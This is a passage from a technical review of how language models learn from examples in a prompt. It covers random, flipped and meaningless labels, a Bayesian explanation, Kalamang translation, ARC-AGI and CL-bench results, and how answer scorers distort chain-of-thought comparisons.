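The scores are approximate, and if each is off by a point, the share could be anywhere from 47 to 71 per cent. The calculation also compares four randomly labelled examples with 16 correctly labelled ones. Adding correctly labelled examples kept helping up to 16, so comparing equal numbers would probably give a higher share.

Half the solutions in the test set were right, so the 8-billion model's zero-shot score of 51 per cent was close to chance. The scorer compared the probabilities of "True" and "False", so examples can't have raised the score by making the model's answers easier to parse. But a model that answers "True" to everything would also score 50 per cent. Examples with equal numbers of each label could raise its score by correcting that bias, or by making it clear that the model should check the arithmetic. The scores alone don't distinguish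 these two explanations.

In a fourth dataset, the task was to judge whether a man or a woman had written a blog post. Examples with random labels led to significantly worse scores than no examples, so the share is negative. The 70-billion-parameter model scored about 75 per cent zero-shot and only about 78 per cent with many correct labels. The denominator is therefore about three points, and a small error in either score would change the share a lot. When correct labels add so little, reporting the three scores is more useful than reporting their ratio.

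The correct-label score also depends on the inputs chosen for the examples. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports experiments on sentiment, logic and arithmetic that varied the examples' inputs while keeping the task the same and the answers correct. The changed examples could substantially reduce performance, especially for smaller models and harder tasks. A poor choice of inputs can therefore lower the correct-label score, the denominator, even when every label is right.

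### How a wrong label can identify the right task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed an account that makes the survival of these gains less surprising. During training, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading in order to predict the next word. A prompt with examples calls for the same inference. The model weighs possible tasks, which the paper calls concepts, by how well they fit the prompt:

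p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over the possible tasks. (The paper writes it as an integral.) As examples accumulate, one task should come to dominate.

In an invented example, a model assigns probabilities to two explanations of the film-review prompt. The first is that the prompt is a list of reviews labelled by sentiment, where the right label appears 95 per cent of the time and the wrong one 5 per cent. This explanation starts with a probability of only 1 per cent. The second is that the prompt is some other text, where almost any word could follow "Sentiment:" and "positive" and "negative" each have a probability of 1 per cent, whatever the review.

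A correctly labelled example is 95 times as probable if the prompt is a list. A wrongly labelled one is still 5 times as probable, because even the wrong label is one of the two words the list uses. After four examples:

| Labels | Evidence for the list | Probability of the list |
|---|---|---|
| All four right | 95⁴ ≈ 81 million to 1 | over 99.99% |
| Two right, two wrong | 95² × 5² = 225,625 to 1 | 99.96% |
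| All four wrong | 5⁴ = 625 to 1 | 86% |

With all four labels wrong, the model would label a new favourable review "positive" with a probability of 82 per cent (0.86 × 0.95, plus a negligible amount from the other text), up from 2 per cent without the examples. The wrong labels still identified the task, which the model had learned to do correctly in training.

Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, prediction becomes as good as possible if the evidence each example gives about the task outweighs the noise from joining unrelated examples. The proof assumes correctly labelled examples and training text from a simplified random process. They also trained small models on such text and found that the models learned from examples, but did not test wrong labels. A post from the Stanford AI Lab extended the idea to the results of Min and colleagues, arguing that random labels remove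 only one source of evidence and leave the inputs, the label space and the format.

The invented case leaves out a possibility the model should also account for, a list whose labels have nothing to do with the reviews. Suppose the model initially assigns such a list a probability 100 times lower than that of a list labelled by sentiment. After four examples, two of them mislabelled, the sentiment list is still 3.6 times as probable as the arbitrary one. After 16 examples, eight of them mislabelled, the arbitrary list is almost 5,900 times as probable as the sentiment list, and the probability of "positive" for a favourable review falls to just over 50 per cent.

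An ideal learner would still answer "positive", but with hardly any confidence. Kossen and colleagues found a similar pattern, with probabilities falling well before accuracy does. The Bayesian account can fit either result, because random labels do little harm if the model gives arbitrary lists a tiny starting probability, and a lot if it doesn't. So the account explains how a gain could survive, but doesn't predict how much of it will.

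Whether large models work this way is an open question. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that Bayesian predictors described the strategies of models trained on mixtures of tasks. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* applied a stricter test to language models. A Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it would make after seeing one more example, since otherwise it could predict how its own view would change. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), the models violated this requirement. The account may still be a useful approximation for a prompt with a few examples.

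### What the retained and lost parts of a gain contain

Replacing correct labels with random ones doesn't fully separate learning from format matching. The gain that remains with random labels can't be only format matching, because GPT-J lost up to 16 points when Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences. Real inputs help the model to recognise the task even when their labels are random. They may also teach it something about the texts, such as how long a site's reviews tend to be.

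A high share also doesn't show that the model is unable to learn from labels. On plain film reviews, correct labels match what the model would have predicted anyway, so it has nothing new to learn from them. Min and colleagues acknowledged this in a reply to reviewers, saying they expected their finding to hold only if the model had already learned something in training about how inputs relate to labels. On the invented film benchmark, where any complaint makes a review negative, random labels could retain the whole gain on plain reviews and none of it on mixed ones, so the share is more informative if the two kinds are scored separately.

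The points lost when random labels replace correct ones can overstate what a model learned from the correct labels, because random labels can also do harm. GPT-J's score on SST-2 shows this most plainly. Correct labels raised it by about 15 points, and replacing them with random labels lowered it by 37. If the whole drop measured learning, the model would have learned about two and a half times as much as it gained. Yoo and colleagues capped the ratio of the drop to the gain at 1, which hides the excess.

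*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows that the labels in examples can mislead a model. Six base models read short descriptions and had to answer "dog" or "cat". With no examples, several scored 90 to 100 per cent. When all eight examples had the label "cat", the six models recognised at most 12 per cent of the dogs. Qwen3-8B recognised 86 per cent of them with balanced labels, 42 per cent when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were.

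Nonsense labels had a similar effect. When the examples were labelled "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the models gave those five words a combined 42 to 67 per cent of the probability, and "dog" less than 0.2 per cent. Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account, because varied nonsense should carry no information. That seems too strong, since the examples are good evidence that answers come from an odd set of words, and a Bayesian model that allowed for such tasks would use those words too. The result is harder to reconcile with the narrower version of the account, in which examples only select among tasks familiar from training.

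Random labels can mislead a model when chance makes them lopsided. With four examples and two possible labels, one draw in eight gives all four the same label. Shrivastava and colleagues mostly avoided this by making half their random labels true and half false. But even balanced random labels can mislead a model, so the difference in performance between correct and random labels is best treated as an upper estimate of what the model learned from the pairing of inputs with labels. The estimate is rough because knowledge the model already had can mask an ability to learn. Testing that ability directly requires using reversed or arbitrary labels to teach a rule the model could not already know.

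## Test whether the model can learn a new rule from the examples

Random labels remove information from the examples. Researchers can instead add a rule that the model cannot supply from memory, then check whether its answers follow it. They usually do this by changing the labels, which lets them reuse existing classification benchmarks.

One version flips the labels, so that favourable reviews are "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive":

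```
Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect cast.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I would happily watch it again tomorrow.
Sentiment:
```

When the labels in the examples are flipped, a model that goes by the ordinary meaning of the words labels a positive text "positive", while a model that follows the examples labels it "negative". A model that scores 90 per cent with correct labels will still score 90 against the original labels if it ignores the flipping, and 10 if it reverses every answer. A fall to 50 doesn't show that it learned the reversed rule, because a model merely confused by the labels would score the same by guessing.

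The other version uses meaningless labels:

```
A warm, funny film with a perfect cast.
foo

Two hours I will never get back.
bar

I would happily watch it again tomorrow.
```

The words "Review" and "Sentiment" are gone because they would give the task away. To beat guessing, the model has to work out from the pairs which word goes with which kind of review. (Two pairs are too few for this, since "foo" might mean a review that mentions the cast.)

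Failure is easier to interpret when the labels are meaningless. A model that answers "positive" to the flipped prompt may have failed to detect the pattern, or it may have treated the labels as mistakes and given the true answer. Using "foo" and "bar" rules out the second explanation, because neither label is correct until the examples define it.

### Meaningless labels

Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and abstract labels on 16 classification datasets, using base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. The abstract labels were numbers, letters or symbols. Even these can carry associations (the models linked "0" with negative sentiment), so Pan and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels to classes for every prompt.

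With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models did about equally badly however many examples they had, while large models improved steeply as examples were added. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. The largest LLaMA model scored slightly lower with abstract labels than with correct ones, but showed the same trend. Accuracy improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

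These slopes are good evidence that large models use the pairing of inputs with labels. The flat line for random labels is harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues took it to mean that task recognition doesn't improve with scale, but random labels also hurt performance, and Kossen and colleagues found that this harm grows with model size and the number of examples. Task recognition could be improving while the growing harm hides the gain. The random-label prompts also described the task in words and the abstract-label prompts didn't, so the gap between the two lines doesn't measure the effect of the labels alone.

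Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, repeated the three conditions on copies of open models saved at intervals during training. They argue that recognition and learning compete, because random-label and abstract-label accuracy often moved in opposite directions from one copy to the next, for some models more than half the time. But two unrelated fluctuating scores would also move in opposite directions about half the time. Their better evidence is that models with more intense competition tended to have lower final few-shot accuracy (a correlation of −0.59).

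Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, replaced the natural labels in seven tasks with "foo" and "bar", usually giving 16 examples per class. Accuracy fell only a little for large models and much more for small ones. On a test of whether one text follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters stayed near chance, while the 540-billion version did much better. On easier tasks, including classifying film reviews, even small models did better than chance.

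### Flipped labels

Jerry Wei and colleagues also flipped the labels on six tasks with two labels each. Measured against the original labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, so the model followed the reversed rule on 77.5 per cent of questions. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell only to about 50 per cent. They conclude that the ability to override the ordinary meaning of labels emerges as models get larger.

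With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31 per cent, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest model. The tuned models did worse than PaLM at learning labels only when the labels contradicted what the words mean, so they seem less likely to follow such labels rather than unable to learn them. Tuning does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002, which does not show it, also belongs to a family of models tuned to follow instructions.

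Kossen and colleagues dispute both parts of the claim about scale. In their tests, small models did change their predictions when the labels were flipped, and large models did not fully overcome their existing biases. Models did better than chance on the flipped rule, but their predictions remained much less certain than with correct labels, and the gap levelled off as examples filled the available input. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped at first, but not once examples had accumulated. Arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" were easier to learn than flipped ones and harder than correct ones.

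The two groups disagree partly because they measured different things. If a model sees examples with reversed labels and then gives "negative" a probability of 60 per cent for every favourable review, it passes Jerry Wei and colleagues' test because it has reversed all those answers, but it fails Kossen and colleagues' test because it would have been far more confident with correct labels.

Kossen and colleagues also changed the rule partway through the prompt. After equal numbers of examples with ordinary and flipped labels, the models' predictions tended to follow whichever rule came last. A flipped-label score can therefore depend on the position of any exceptions in the prompt, as well as their number.

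They extrapolated their view that old preferences have a permanent effect from a plateau, because the models had no room for more examples. Models that accept longer inputs can be tested with many more. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) ran such a test, in which a model has to learn flipped labels for the sentiment of financial news. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports a three-label version of the same test, in which the model switched to the flipped labels but needed substantially more examples than it had needed to adopt a persona. Failure with a few examples is therefore weak evidence that a model would fail with hundreds. Fine-tuning may still work better. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting alone did badly when "yes" and "no" were swapped, and that fine-tuning did significantly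 better.

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, giving them up to eight examples. On tasks with more than two labels, "flipping" meant replacing each label with another under a fixed scheme. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with eight examples, in per cent.

| Dataset | Zero-shot accuracy | Accuracy, correct labels | Flipped labels: ordinary answer | Flipped labels: answer the examples imply |
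|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |

With flipped examples, the model's answers on the film reviews split almost evenly between the two rules. On AG News, about a third of its answers fitted neither rule. On QQP, examples with every label wrong raised accuracy against the correct labels by 31 points, so wrong labels again helped a model do the right task.

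Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot reverse the meaning of labels, and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The scores in the table show that eight examples disrupted the model's usual labelling but did not replace it with the flipped rule. Each prompt also included an ordinary instruction, such as to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG, so the examples had to overcome that instruction as well as the model's usual labelling.

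*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about small models. It compares transformers, the usual design for language models, with two alternative designs, and reports that all the models gained from flipped examples, including some with little more than a billion weights. But a model can gain without learning the flipped rule. With two labels, a model that gets 80 per cent right by the ordinary rule starts at 20 per cent by the flipped one. If the examples merely reduced it to guessing, its score on the flipped rule would rise by 30 points. A gain therefore shows that the model has learned the flipped rule only if its final score on that rule is well above 50 per cent.

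### New names for a familiar distinction

Even if a model scores perfectly with "foo" and "bar" as labels, it may still be sorting reviews by sentiment, as it learned to do in training, and taking only the label names from the prompt. Pan and colleagues acknowledged this objection.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, tested this idea on small transformers that they trained from scratch on artificial data, so that they knew exactly which tasks were unfamiliar. In their imitation of a task with abstract labels, each input x is a list of numbers, and its label comes from a long numbered list:

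position in the list = floor(0.4 · (w · x)) + s

The product w · x is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. It is analogous to a review's sentiment, and rounding it down sorts the inputs into groups. The shift s determines which labels the groups receive, like an experimenter's choice of "foo" and "bar". Both w and s stay fixed within a prompt, and the model has to infer them from the examples.

Only the model trained on a wide range of shifts could use labels it had not seen in training. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a quadratic function, which squares the inputs first, wider training no longer helped, even when the right label appeared in the prompt. The models had learned to apply new labels to a familiar kind of function, but not to an unfamiliar one.

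They then tested the base model Llama-3-8B on a new rule. The rule assigned each word one of ten labels by applying a random matrix to the list of numbers by which the model represents the word. Accuracy stayed close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. It was much higher when the same word-label pairs recurred in the prompt and the model could look up the answer. A small model trained on such rules could also do the classification task, so the task was possible. But the rule can't be stated in terms of what the words mean, and a person reading the prompt would not find it either. The result shows only that Llama-3-8B cannot learn an arbitrary rule from examples, and it may still be able to learn other new rules.

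Their test with reversed words is closer to something a person might try. The examples might pair each word with its opposite spelled backwards, so the answer for "hot" would be "dloc", from "cold". Llama-3-8B more often reversed the given word and answered "toh". Finding an opposite and reversing a word were both familiar steps, but the model tended to use a simpler rule that fitted only part of the pattern.

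One way to meet the objection is to test a new distinction as well as new names. Kossen and colleagues did this with private messages between two of the paper's authors. Each model saw messages labelled by writer and had to identify the writer of another one. The messages had never been public, so the models could not have learned from their training data how these two people wrote to each other. Every model tested except Falcon-7B-Instruct beat guessing, and larger Llama 2 models did better than smaller ones. This is stronger evidence of learning than success with "foo" and "bar", although the models presumably knew already that people differ in spelling, punctuation and favourite topics.

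The invented film benchmark allows a similar test. A tester could label every review that contains a complaint "bar" and every other review "foo", include several mixed reviews among the examples, and score the mixed test reviews separately. A model that has only learned to write "foo" for "positive" and "bar" for "negative" will do well on the plain reviews and badly on mostly favourable ones that contain a complaint.

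### How much variety a model needs in training

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the conditions under which a model goes beyond the tasks it trained on. They trained small transformers on linear functions, y = w · x, with ten numbers in each input. Each task is a direction w in ten-dimensional space, which the model infers from up to 50 examples. The training directions all lay within a chosen angle of one fixed direction. An angle of 180 degrees would include every possible task.

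Models trained on a narrow range of tasks did well on new tasks inside that range and poorly on tasks outside it. Once the angle of the training range passed about 120 degrees, models did almost equally well on all tasks, including those pointing the opposite way from the centre of the range. With noise added to the outputs, this change came at about 135 degrees.

The gap in the training data was smaller than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions, about 94 per cent of directions lie within 120 degrees of a fixed one, and more than 99 per cent lie within 135 degrees. The models therefore needed to train on nearly all directions before they handled the rest equally well. But some generalisation began at 45 degrees, which covers less than 1 per cent of directions.

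Goddard and colleagues' unfamiliar tasks were all still linear functions, whereas Wang and colleagues tested quadratic functions, which came from a different family. Both experiments suggest that whether a transformer can learn a new task from examples depends on how that task relates to its training. Nobody can measure how a film site's labelling rule relates to everything in a language model's training text, which contains far more kinds of task than either experiment did. So experiments on small models can show that success or failure is possible, but researchers can't use them to predict how a large language model will do on a particular rule.

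### Translating Kalamang

*Machine Translation from One Book* (Tanzer et al., 2024) tests whether models can learn something far more complex than two labels. It uses Kalamang, a newly documented language that was almost absent from training data. The model is given a grammar book in the prompt and must translate between Kalamang and English. The results suggested that models could learn to translate from the book.

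But a grammar book also contains many translated sentences, which are ordinary few-shot examples. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated these examples from the grammar explanations. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 sentences and scored its translations with chrF++, which is higher when a translation shares more short sequences of letters and words with the reference translation.

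| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Book's translated sentences and words only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The translated material did about as well as the whole book for translation into English, with less than a fifth of the text. In the other direction, the whole book led by 3.6 points. Aycock and colleagues removed most of that lead by laying out the translated sentences more cleanly, with a note on the meaning of each part of a word. This raised the score without the explanations to 33.7. They also found that a prompt's score closely tracked how many of the test sentences' words it contained. They conclude that the explanations themselves did not significantly improve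 translation.

So the model gained about 20 points from translated sentences and words in a language it hardly knew. Recognising the task can't explain that gain, because the instruction already asked for a translation. But the word list alone produced most of it, which means much of what the model learned from the prompt was probably vocabulary rather than grammar. Choosing five examples to match each word in the test sentence gave a score of 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, higher than with the whole book, using a prompt of only about 800 tokens. This looks a lot like the lookup that Llama-3-8B managed in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

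Grammar seemed to help a little in another test, where the model had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from one with its words rearranged. Adding a description of the language's grammatical features, such as its word order rules, to the translated material improved accuracy by up to 3 points. These results come from one small model from 2024, and a stronger model might make better use of a grammar book.

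### Newer models and unfamiliar material

The ARC-AGI puzzles test much more directly whether a model can infer a rule from examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two people without special training.

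Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on these puzzles rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. Competition entries can adapt to each puzzle while solving it, which may include changing a model's weights, so their scores don't necessarily show in-context learning. But general-purpose models have also done well. LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 85 per cent by June 2026. Developers may have trained such models on similar puzzles, which would make the format and common elements familiar. However, each puzzle combines those elements differently, and the solver can find the combination only in the examples. A score of 85 per cent therefore strongly suggests that the model learned many of the rules from the prompt.

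Models score much lower on long, realistic material. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 bodies of new or obscure material, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an unfamiliar product, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The one model tested without this material solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks. With it, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. Most of the material states its rules instead of illustrating them with examples, so the benchmark tests a broader kind of learning from the prompt than learning from examples.

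The scoring is also strict, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, which number about 17 on average. A model with a 92 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would meet all 17 only 24 per cent of the time. Real criteria are not independent, but the calculation shows that a model can solve only 24 per cent of tasks while getting most of the details right.

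One category in CL-bench comes closer to testing whether a model can learn from examples, because the model has to find regularities in data or work within a simulated environment. The ten models solved about 12 per cent of these tasks on average, and Dou and colleagues conclude that discovering a law is harder than applying a stated one. Their more detailed results support this less clearly, since GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 per cent of the tasks based on experimental data, more than its overall rate, but only 16.8 per cent of those based on observational data.

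Dou and colleagues found format errors in 35 per cent of GPT-5.1's failures, often alongside other mistakes. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the requirements that answers had to meet, including local rules, formats and what counts as a complete answer. The user's question left out 76.7 per cent of them, but 95.5 per cent could be traced to the material in the prompt. On such tasks, the expected format is one of the new things the model has to learn from the prompt.

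## Test whether worked solutions improve reasoning

A worked solution, such as the one for the bakery problem in the first section, could teach a method as well as an answer. If such solutions raise a model's score on other word problems, the model may have learned something about solving them. Or it may only have started writing out steps, which it could already do, or ending with "The answer is", which makes its answer easier for the scorer to find.

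Four controls help to separate these explanations:

| Control | In the bakery prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot instruction | "Let's think step by step", with no examples | Whether the model only needed to be told to write out steps |
| Invalid steps | "Three trays of 12 rolls make 15 rolls" | Whether the steps have to be right |
| Masked or shuffled text | "XXX XXX XXX", or the same words in random order | Whether the content of the solution matters |
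| Solution by a stronger model | A longer solution that checks its own arithmetic | Whether ordinary solutions are too simple to teach the model anything |

The instruction is the most important control. A worked solution implicitly asks for steps, so comparing it with a bare question credits the examples with something that one sentence might have done. A fairer measure is

gain from examples = score(instruction + examples) − score(instruction alone)

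### The first gains and the first doubts

In the original chain-of-thought experiments, Wei and colleagues raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K from about 18 per cent with answer-only examples to 57 per cent with worked solutions. They also had a model write a row of dots instead of steps, or give its answer before the steps. Neither method did much better than the answer-only prompt, so the improvement apparently depended on writing real steps before answering.

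Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect with no examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent. The model could already do much of the arithmetic, and the added sentence led it to write out the steps.

Boshi Wang and colleagues then kept the worked solutions but made their reasoning invalid. The models still reached 80 to 90 per cent of the performance they had with valid steps. Keeping the steps relevant to the question and in a sensible order mattered more than keeping them valid. Like examples with random labels, a wrong solution can still show what kind of answer the prompt calls for.

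### A scorer that missed boxed answers

By 2025, most models wrote out steps for arithmetic without being told to. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether worked solutions still helped. They gave instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, LLaMA3, Gemma2 and Ministral families the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and 5,000 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. In every prompt, including the zero-shot one, they told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a LaTeX box.

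Two common evaluation programs, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, ignored the boxed answer and took the last number in the output. In one case the model correctly boxed 6, but the scorer extracted 12. The worked solutions ended with their answers, so a model that imitated them was more likely to stop there, and the last number was more likely to be the model's answer. With this scoring method, prompts with examples consistently beat the zero-shot prompt. When Cheng and colleagues changed the scorer to read the boxed answer, the zero-shot score rose above all the others.

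That first comparison is lopsided because they corrected only the zero-shot score. Their next experiment used the corrected scorer throughout. They tried seven ways of picking eight worked solutions from the training data, including random choice, similarity to the test question and number of steps. On both benchmarks, most models scored about the same with the examples as with the zero-shot prompt, or worse. Varying the number of examples produced a few gains of around 0.2 points, or about three GSM8K problems. On MATH, nearly every combination scored lower than zero-shot.

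Examples can change which problems a model gets right without improving its overall score. Without examples, LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong. Adding eight examples fixed 92 of those answers but broke 91 others, leaving 182 wrong. Long and colleagues saw a similar balance in classification. The outcome changed on about one GSM8K problem in seven, although Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore worked solutions. Any small change of wording might have had the same effect.

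### What the masking and noise tests can show

The scorer also affects what the other experiments mean:

| Test by Cheng and colleagues | Scorer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Masking parts of the examples | Uncorrected | The more they masked, the lower the score |
| Seven ways of choosing examples | Corrected | About equal to zero-shot, or worse |
| Weaker and older models | Corrected | Some gained significantly |
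| Solutions by stronger models | Not stated | Better than ordinary solutions, seldom better than zero-shot |
| Noise in the solutions | Not stated | Little change in most settings |

In the masking test, Cheng and colleagues first replaced the examples' questions with "xxx", then the reasoning as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage and ended at the uncorrected zero-shot level. They take this to confirm that examples mainly guide the format of the answer. But an uncorrected score falls whenever fewer outputs end in the right number, whether the model reasoned worse or merely kept writing after the boxed answer. Rescoring the stored outputs with the corrected scorer would show which happened, and if the decline disappeared, their conclusion would be sound.

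The noise test is probably better evidence. The researchers left the questions intact but replaced half or all of the words in each solution with "XXX", or shuffled the words. Accuracy barely changed in most settings, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with half the words missing. With the uncorrected scorer, solutions made entirely of "XXX" should have lowered accuracy sharply, as they did in the masking test, so the researchers probably used the corrected scorer here. If so, Qwen2.5 models did not need the content of the solutions. But they did as well without any examples, so, as in the random-label test, this doesn't show that they were unable to learn from one.

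Perhaps the ordinary solutions were too easy to teach these models anything. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried solutions by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, and by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that rereads the question and checks its calculations as it goes. The tested models generally scored higher with these than with eight ordinary solutions. With six solutions by Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen2.5-72B even beat its zero-shot score on MATH. But the tested models did not start checking their own work as DeepSeek-R1 does.

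Worked solutions helped LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, two older models, and the small LLaMA3.2-1B. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the similarly small Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with no examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the solutions supplied reasoning steps that weaker models have trouble producing, while newer models had already learned such steps in training. That seems likely, but format could still account for some of the gain. A scorer that checks only boxed answers misses any answer given without a box, and older models probably omit the box more often. Counting the boxed answers in the outputs with and without examples would show whether this contributed to the gain.

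### The same solutions under two scorers

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, kept the model's solutions fixed and changed only how they extracted the answer. One scorer looked for four hash signs followed by a number, which is how GSM8K's own solutions end. The alternative was to ask the model to restate its final answer as a single number. These are the GSM8K accuracies of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, averaged over ten runs:

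| Prompt and scoring | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| 1 GSM8K solution, hash signs | 60.8 | 3.0 | 10.6 |
| 1 GSM8K solution, restated number | 72.2 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| 16 GSM8K solutions, hash signs | 72.2 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| 16 GSM8K solutions, restated number | 72.3 | 84.5 | 79.3 |
| 16 solutions by the model itself | 85.2 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

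Going from one example to 16 raised Qwen2.5's score by 78 points when answers were identified by the hash signs, but lowered it slightly when they were identified by the restated numbers. The extra examples had taught the model where to put the hash signs.

Whether worked solutions help Llama 3.1 depends on the baseline. With sixteen GSM8K solutions in the prompt, it scores 12 points higher than with the bare problem but 2 points lower than with the one-sentence instruction. The best result for examples is in the last row, where solutions that Llama 3.1 had written itself under that instruction raise its score 3 points above the instruction's. With eight of these solutions, the gain was only 0.6 points.

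Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, lost more than 11 points when its prompt contained GSM8K's solutions. Fewer than 1 per cent of its restated answers were unusable, so the drop was a real loss of accuracy. Solutions that Mathstral had written itself did little or no harm. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating an unfamiliar style distracts a model from the problem. They overstate the harm to Qwen2.5, saying that it never scored above 83.4 per cent with GSM8K solutions. In their own results it scored 87.6 per cent with four examples, only a point below its score when given the problem alone.

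### Logic and calendar questions

These results come from school and competition mathematics, where recent models have had a great deal of practice. Worked solutions still gave large gains in logic. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* reports scores on ProverQA, a set of generated logic questions, with no examples and with eight worked solutions. On the hard questions:

| Model | No examples | 8 worked solutions |
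|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 |

Qwen2.5-72B gained 16 points here, although ordinary worked solutions had not helped it with mathematics. Part of the gain may come from the model writing out more steps, unless it already reasoned the same way with the zero-shot prompt. The newer models gained less or lost a little, but they started with higher scores.

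The content of the examples made some difference too. Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.8 per cent on the hard questions with the original examples, but 51.9 per cent when the examples' questions had irrelevant facts added and their premises shuffled, with the reasoning and answers unchanged. It scored 53.0 per cent without examples.

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested models on questions about civil time and counted well-formatted answers separately from correct ones. All its few-shot prompts included the same detailed instructions. Going from four examples to eight raised Phi-4's accuracy from 41.0 to 46.4 per cent but left Mistral's at about 36 per cent. In several settings, many well-formatted answers were wrong. The paper concludes that examples help beyond formatting. Confirming this for Phi-4 would require checking that its share of well-formatted answers stayed the same while its accuracy rose.

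### Up to 128 worked solutions

Eight solutions may be too few to teach a method. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used up to 128 solutions on GSM8K, MATH and DetectiveQA, which asks questions about detective novels. They compared four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families with four reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

Adding solutions had erratic effects on the instruction-tuned models, and even Llama 3.3 70B sometimes got worse. The reasoning models generally improved on mathematics. On MATH's geometry problems, Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2 per cent with 16 solutions to 73.1 per cent with 128, while the reasoning it wrote before answering became 24 per cent shorter. Chung and colleagues suggest that the model had learned procedures from the prompt and needed less reasoning.

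Researchers tested whether worked solutions improve reasoning by replacing the reasoning in every example with the reasoning from the first. They kept each example's question and correct final answer. A model that learns methods from the solutions should perform worse with the altered examples.

| Model and reasoning in the examples | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, matching | 57.6 | 67.0 |
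| Qwen3-8B, copied from the first example | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, matching | 66.2 | 73.1 |
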